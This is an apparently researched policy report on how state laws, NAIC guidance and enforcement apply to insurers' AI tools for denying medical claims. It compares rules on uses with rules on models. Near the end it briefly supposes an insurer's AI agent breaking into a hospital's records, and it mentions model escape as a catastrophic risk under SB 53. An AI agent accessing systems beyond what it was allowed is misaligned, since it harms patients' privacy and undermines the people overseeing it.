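| External reviews | 0.7 |
| Denials that external reviewers overturn | 0.3 |

A regulator that relied on external reversals would see one for about every 31,000 denials. If 10% of denials were wrongful, it would see one in 3,100 wrongful denials. If 1% were, it would see one in 310. Even a regulator that saw every case the insurer overturned on appeal would know of 11 wrongful denials out of 1,000.

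The true counts are slightly higher because CMS hides any number below ten. Adding nine hidden external reviews for each of the 157 insurers would raise the figure from 0.7 to 0.9. More importantly, most of these denials are administrative, and patients probably contest medical-necessity denials more often. In Maryland, where the figures cover only medical-necessity denials, about 24 of every 10,000 were changed after a complaint to the regulator. Medicare Advantage patients appeal far more often, and contested 11.5% of prior authorization denials in 2024. The marketplace figures also leave out claims that an insurer first denied and then paid when the doctor resubmitted them, so they miss some mistakes that were fixed without an appeal.

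A regulator would learn more by reviewing a random sample of denials. If it had independent physicians read 200 of the 10,000, they would find about 20 wrongful ones, for an estimated error rate of 10%, plus or minus four percentage points. The sample would also include patients who would never have appealed.

### A study that could settle the matter

The laws start at different times, so researchers could compare the change in denials and appeals after each state's law began with the change over the same months in states whose laws had not yet started. California's law began in January 2025, Maryland's in October 2025, Nebraska's in January 2026, Washington's in June 2026 and Alabama's in October 2026. Colorado's, Georgia's and Utah's follow in January 2027.

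Self-insured plans allow a second comparison. Ana and Ben, the two Californians with cards from the same insurer, see the same doctors, but the law protects only Ana. A new medical guideline or a change in the insurer's software would affect them both. The invented figures below illustrate the comparison, using the share of each group's denials that independent physicians judge wrongful.

| Members | Before | After | Change (points) |
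| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insured, state with a law | 10.0% | 8.0% | −2.0 |
| Self-insured, state with a law | 10.0% | 9.0% | −1.0 |
| Insured, state without one | 10.0% | 9.2% | −0.8 |
| Self-insured, state without one | 10.0% | 9.5% | −0.5 |

Insured members improved by 1.0 point more than self-insured members in states with a law, and by 0.3 points more in states without one. The 0.3-point gap may exist because insurers had been changing their own plans first. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two gaps, 0.7 points.

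That estimate could be too low. If the insurer changed its process for everyone to keep things simple, the law helped Ben too, and subtracting his improvement leaves out part of the law's effect. The second and fourth rows show that self-insured members improved by 0.5 points more in the state with a law, which would suggest that they got some of the benefit too.

Texas allows an even closer comparison because its law applies to each plan only from the plan's first renewal in 2026. Two employers with the same insurer in the same city could have come under the law 11 months apart. Employers that renew in January may differ from those that renew in December, but most chose their renewal month long before anyone proposed the law.

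Getting the data would be the hard part. Insurers report denials, prior authorization requests and appeals to the NAIC for individual and group plans in nearly every state, but only regulators see the full figures. The figures don't cover self-insured plans, and after *Gobeille* the states can't require those plans to hand over their records. Insurers or large employers would have to volunteer the data, or the Labor Department would have to ask for it.

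Then someone has to read the files without knowing which group each patient belongs to. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrongful denials from 10% to 7% among insured members, with no change among self-insured ones, a study would need about 2,900 files in each of the four combinations of group and period, or about 11,700 in all. California's new review organization charges $670 for a standard medical-necessity review by one physician, so reading them at that price would cost about $8 million. Detecting the 0.7-point effect in the table would take roughly 18 times as many files. Delays are cheaper to study because insurers already record the dates. Measuring effects on health would take far more patients, since most wrongful denials do not put anyone in the hospital.

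One insurer could answer Schwarcz's question sooner and for much less. It could hide the tool's recommendation in a random half of its referred cases until the physician had recorded a decision, then have outside doctors review a sample from both halves. The insurer would learn how many wrongful denials the recommendation causes and how many valid requests its physicians deny without it.

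## Rules on uses compared with rules on models

The two best-known lawsuits over insurers' software concern very different tools. Cigna's PxDx matches billing codes, while UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care. Imagine an insurer that uses one tool of each kind in a state-regulated plan, and whose physicians sign the resulting denials within seconds. (UnitedHealth's disputed use of nH Predict was in Medicare Advantage, which these state laws don't reach.)

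California's utilization-review law covers both tools. Washington's AI rules don't cover a tool that works on bills after treatment, and Nebraska's AI provision may not cover one that uses fixed rules.

The same insurer could also face insurance regulators' guidance on AI, a general state law on the use of AI in important decisions, or laws on the developers of the most powerful models.

### The commissioners' model bulletin

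In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which state regulators can issue as guidance to the insurers they oversee. Cole and colleagues counted 24 adoptions by August 2025, including the District of Columbia's. Hilton (2026) reports in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* that about half the states had adopted the bulletin in full or in part by April 2026.

The bulletin covers every kind of insurance and all of an insurer's work, from designing policies to paying claims. Insurers should have a program for governing their AI, with risk controls, internal audits and senior managers who answer to the board. They should keep records on their AI, including systems they bought, because regulators may request the records. They should also tell affected consumers that they use AI.

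The program is supposed to reduce the risk of "adverse consumer outcomes", which the bulletin defines as decisions that harm a consumer "in a manner that violates" existing insurance standards. The bulletin therefore adds supervision and record-keeping duties but no new rule on who may deny care. A denial would not be an adverse consumer outcome merely because software alone issued it, unless state law requires physician review. In that case, the regulator could object to both the denial and the weak program that allowed it.

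Cole and colleagues want the guidance to be more specific about how often insurers should test their models and which baseline tests they should run for fairness, accuracy and declining performance. Without that detail, the imagined insurer could test its predictor whenever it liked, against any benchmark it chose. They also suggest adding a section on AI to the annual statements insurers already file, to show how insurers' use of AI changes over time.

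NAIC has considered going further with a model law on AI. It asked for views on one in May 2025 and was still collecting them that August, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*. Unlike a bulletin, a model law has no effect until a legislature passes it.

### How examiners would look inside a system

NAIC has also been writing a set of questionnaires that examiners can use to find out what AI an insurer has and how the insurer controls it. The fifth draft of this evaluation tool is in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the papers for a late-August meeting. Examiners would normally begin with Exhibit A and use the other exhibits only if the answers gave them a reason to.

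| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What an examiner could learn about the two tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Counts of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and a list of models | That the predictor exists, and possibly that the code-matching tool does |
| B | Its program for governing AI | Whether a person takes part in decisions, how the company finds errors, and whether it cut staff when it brought in AI |
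| C | Details of each high-risk model | Who built the predictor, whether the insurer can change it, and when the insurer last tested it |
| D | The data each model uses | Whether the predictor uses age, race or data from outside vendors |

Exhibit A has a row for utilization review and prior authorization, but the draft's definitions could hide both tools there. The columns on direct consumer impact count AI models, which the draft defines as learning from data, and a table of codes doesn't learn. The insurer could therefore report its code-matching tool as one AI system, or as none, and put zero under consumer impact, although the disputed denials at Cigna came from this kind of tool.

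The predictor is a model, but an insurer could dispute its role. The draft separates tools that "augment" a decision by suggesting an answer from tools that "support" one by supplying information, and it counts only tools that augment or automate decisions as having direct consumer impact. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide, which sounds like support. An examiner could reply that an expected discharge date suggests when to stop paying, especially if managers tell staff to stay close to it.

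Under the draft, insurers set their own risk criteria, but regulators want to see a tool's risk *before* any controls are applied. An insurer therefore could not rate its predictor low-risk on the ground that a physician signs every denial.

None of the exhibits includes a standard question about how long reviewers spend on a file or how often they overrule the tool. But examiners may add questions, and one speaker at the group's August 13 meeting suggested a similar one. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' finances, said an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a system's result, changed it or stopped the process. He also wanted to know whether reviewers have enough information, time and authority to question the system. One example would prove little about thousands of denials, but an insurer's failure to find any would be a concern.

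Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Maryland and Pennsylvania, began testing the questionnaires in March 2026. Most sent them to ten or fewer insurers, and they picked fewer health insurers than property or life insurers, according to the March minutes in NAIC's June meeting papers, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Some states used the questionnaires in formal examinations, and others used them as a survey. The working group planned to consider a final version at NAIC's fall meeting.

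Insurers' trade groups objected that taking part in the NAIC pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, and that companies' answers could lead to penalties (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose members cover or administer coverage for 118 million people, asked NAIC to narrow its requests and respect the confidentiality terms in insurers' contracts with AI vendors (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

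In NAIC's survey, 12% of health insurers said they used data or models from outside companies under contracts that limit what regulators can learn. If examiners deferred to such a contract, they would learn little from Exhibit C about a purchased predictive model. California's regulators are in a stronger position because the state's utilization-review act requires the tool itself to be open to inspection.

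States keep the answers confidential, but examiners could still use them to decide whose case files to read. In November, California's insurance department separately asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### The GEICO settlement

The clearest example of enforcement connected to the bulletin comes from car insurance. Clark Hill's *Pennsylvania AG Settles with GEICO over Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a settlement that Pennsylvania's attorney general, David Sunday, announced in May 2026. GEICO was reviewing a new customer in Philadelphia during her first 60 days when an AI tool flagged her for further checks. The company asked her for more information, found her answer insufficient and canceled the policy. She kept driving for some time,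 thinking she was still insured.

Attorney General Sunday alleged that GEICO had canceled a customer's policy without adequate notice, which would have been just as wrong if a clerk rather than an AI tool had flagged her file. He described the problem as unfair or confusing insurance practices, including how the tool fitted into GEICO's communication with customers, and did not object to the use of AI as such.

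The settlement requires GEICO to follow the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's guidance on AI, which is based on the bulletin. Among other things, GEICO must maintain a governance program, look for bias in its models, and take responsibility for tools it buys from vendors. The department issued the guidance to every insurer in the state, and the settlement makes it enforceable against GEICO.

The case also shows the limits of this kind of enforcement. The case began with a complaint from one customer, who learned that something was wrong because she had lost her insurance. A patient whose vitamin D claim fails a code check may never suspect that software was involved. The settlement deals with notice and governance, so it gives little evidence of whether the tool was right to flag her.

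### Colorado's general law

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. SB 205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, health care and insurance. Developers and the organizations using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Organizations using the systems also had to run risk-management programs and assess each system's impact.

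SB 205's focus on discrimination was its main weakness when applied to the two tools. A predictor that cuts off nursing care too early for patients of every race, sex and age alike causes harm without discriminating, and so does a batch of denials that nobody read. Although SB 205 was written for the whole economy, it also treated an insurer as compliant if it was already subject to Colorado's insurance rules on discriminatory algorithms and data, which left insurers largely to their usual regulator.

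Cole and colleagues explain that Colorado first required life insurers to check whether their algorithms and outside consumer data led to racial discrimination, then extended the regulation to car and health insurers in October 2025. But a tool that works from a patient's diagnosis and mobility may use little outside consumer data.

SB 205 never took effect in its original form. Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed it, and legislators postponed the start date after failing to agree on changes. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated free speech and equal protection, was too vague, and burdened interstate commerce. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated equal protection by effectively making developers consider race and sex when they designed and monitored their systems. Three days later a federal court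 put enforcement on hold, according to Manatt Health.

In May the legislature replaced SB 205 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the developers' duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, and it usually lets companies inform consumers through a website notice. It also exempts most uses by organizations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, and by vendors that handle patients' data for them. It therefore does almost nothing about either tool. Manatt thought it was unclear how the Justice Department would proceed.

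The department's argument could also threaten the bans on discriminatory tools in some utilization-review laws, such as California's and Maryland's. It would be weak against a rule that a physician must make the denial, because such a rule doesn't require anyone to consider race or sex.

### Frontier-model laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to *New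 York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

Neither of the insurer's tools comes close to the threshold. PxDx needed no training. Training a simple statistical model on six million records, with 100 facts about each patient, might take around a trillion operations, and the threshold is 100 trillion times higher. The insurer isn't a frontier developer either, regardless of its revenue.

The answer changes only a little if the insurer replaces both tools with a frontier model that reads charts and recommends denials. The model's developer would then have duties under SB 53, but those duties concern catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Thousands of separate wrongful denials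 would not qualify, even if they harmed more people.

SB 53 does not cover insurance claims and was never meant to, so the omission isn't a failure of the law. It does show that a state could adopt strict rules on frontier models and still not regulate insurers' denials.

| Approach | Code-matching tool | Length-of-stay predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilization-review laws | California's bars it from denying care; some states' wording misses it | Most bar it from deciding alone, and several limit the use of group data |
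| NAIC bulletin | Possibly covered; no ban on automated denials | Covered; the insurer must govern it, with no ban on automated denials |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Little effect: aimed at discrimination, with insurers largely left to insurance rules | Little effect, for the same reasons |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Insurer and vendor exempt | Insurer and vendor exempt |
| Frontier-model laws | Not covered | Not covered |

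### The case for regulating uses

Insurance departments already license insurers, examine their files and can fine them, so the people enforcing a rule on utilization review know what a denial letter should contain. The White House's March framework makes a broader version of this argument. It recommends relying on existing regulators in each sector instead of a new federal AI agency, according to Shana Oppenheim's summary in the NAIC minutes.

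Another argument is that risk depends on the setting, which was Newsom's reason for vetoing a general AI safety bill in 2024. Imsirovic made much the same point to the insurance commissioners when Connecticut's commissioner, Joshua Hershman, asked whether regulators should distinguish systems by type or by risk. Imsirovic answered that control should depend on the use and the stakes, because an agent making narrow changes to policies may need less control than the same kind of agent paying claims.

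He added that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave frontier models ten times the computing budget on simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59% without retraining. An insurer could likewise change the risk while keeping the same model, by giving it access to more records or letting it send letters, and a rule on the final decision would still apply.

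Rules on uses can also avoid arguments about technology, as Arizona's law does by never mentioning AI. They start from a harm lawmakers can describe, which here is a patient losing coverage for care without anyone considering the case.

Rules on uses are easier to pass, and the bills in Washington, Texas and California all won large majorities. Levy (2026) found in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to, while Congress had stalled. But the bills may have won broad support partly because they demand little, since most insurers said they already left denials to physicians.

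### The case against

The most common objection is that fifty legislatures will write different versions of the same rule. AHIP raises this objection about rules for insurers. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about health AI generally, based on the history of medical devices. Before 1976 the FDA had no power to review devices before they went on sale, and some states wrote their own rules. California required its own approval for new devices. A federal committee linked devices to 751 deaths and more than 10,000 injuries over ten years. Congress then gave the FDA authority to review devices and barred states from adding different requirements, but left the use of devices in medical practice to the states.

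The comparison supports a single standard for products better than a single rule for insurers. Under the division Congress chose in 1976, a state could still decide who may make a medical decision. Congress also paired preemption with federal review to replace the state rules, and Thomason and colleagues want the same for AI. Without a replacement, preemption would only remove protections.

Copying has been imperfect even among states that want the same thing, as Maryland's small departures from California's text show.

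Rules on uses also miss any use they don't name, which in most states includes downcoding. The bulletin covers downcoding because it applies to all of an insurer's work. That breadth matters outside health insurance too, since 80% of the car insurers that NAIC surveyed in 2021 were using, planning to use or exploring AI for claims.

A third problem is that regulators of uses see the insurer but little of the vendor. Suppose five insurers in five states buy the same tool for summarizing charts, and an update makes it miss therapy notes in scanned faxes. Each insurer sees a few more denials, and each state examines one company at most, so only the vendor might notice the pattern. Imsirovic warned the commissioners about such shared dependencies, in which one weakness at a technology provider affects many insurers that each look only at their own operations.

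NAIC has started to deal with vendors directly. In December 2025 another of its working groups published a draft framework for regulating companies that supply insurers with data and models, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025). Oliva's proposal for state validation of coverage algorithms goes further.

The laws' wording can also go out of date. Most of them assume that a tool produces an answer and a clinician then decides. An AI agent could choose which records to request, decide when a file is complete, and pick the cases a physician sees first. It might determine much of the outcome without ever "denying" anything. Imsirovic said in August that insurers were still mostly in the early pilot stages with agents, partly out of caution about regulation. He recommended controls that the laws mostly do not require, including a log of every action and a way to stop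 the system and undo what it did.

### Would consumer-protection law be enough?

AHIP has asked states to rely on existing law where possible, and enforcement so far gives that view some support. According to Darch (2026), in *New Sheriff in Town?*, no state had enforced its newly enacted health AI laws as of June 2026, and the cases that did go forward used older laws. Clark Hill concludes from the GEICO settlement that ordinary consumer-protection and insurance law applies fully to AI.

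Consumer-protection law can also reach AI vendors. Texas's attorney general alleged that Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, advertised very low rates of invented output without enough evidence. The company settled without paying a penalty or admitting liability. For five years it must back up the accuracy figures in its marketing and tell customers about its products' risks.

A vendor that exaggerated the accuracy of a length-of-stay predictor would be open to the same charge. But even if the vendor described its predictor honestly, an insurer could misuse it by stopping payment on the predicted day. General law against deception helps only if the insurer misled someone. The Cigna and UnitedHealth plaintiffs could point to promises in their plan documents, but an insurer could remove such promises from next year's documents.

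The Cigna suit also relied on California's older physician rule. Because that rule governs utilization review, its success is evidence for regulating uses, though not necessarily for writing new rules about AI. A state that already has a clear physician rule gains less from an AI law than a state without one.

Specific laws can also offer a better remedy. Darch writes that in Georgia, care counts as approved if an insurer fails to meet the physician-oversight requirement. This helps the patient directly, whereas a fine goes to the state.

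### Combining the approaches

Darch describes the AI laws as an additional route alongside general consumer protection that also gives regulators information through audits and reports. Thomason and colleagues would have a federal agency set standards for health AI products while states govern medical practice. They acknowledge that many administrative tools currently fall outside the FDA's authority, so it might take a new law for any product standard to cover the imagined insurer's software.

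California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1120, which regulates a use of AI, in 2024 and SB 53, which regulates AI models, a year later. If an insurer runs an agent on a frontier model and the agent breaks into a hospital's records, SB 53 may require the model's developer to report a safety incident. It doesn't require the insurer to tell a patient why it ended her nursing care. SB 1120 requires a physician to make that decision, but it doesn't require anyone to test the model for dangerous abilities before thousands of other companies start using it.

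Combining rules on uses with rules on models creates overlap, which AHIP objects to. An insurer might describe the same predictor to an examiner, in a public notice and in a yearly certificate. States could cut some of that work without dropping any protection. NAIC's draft already lets an insurer point to answers it gave another state if they are still current.
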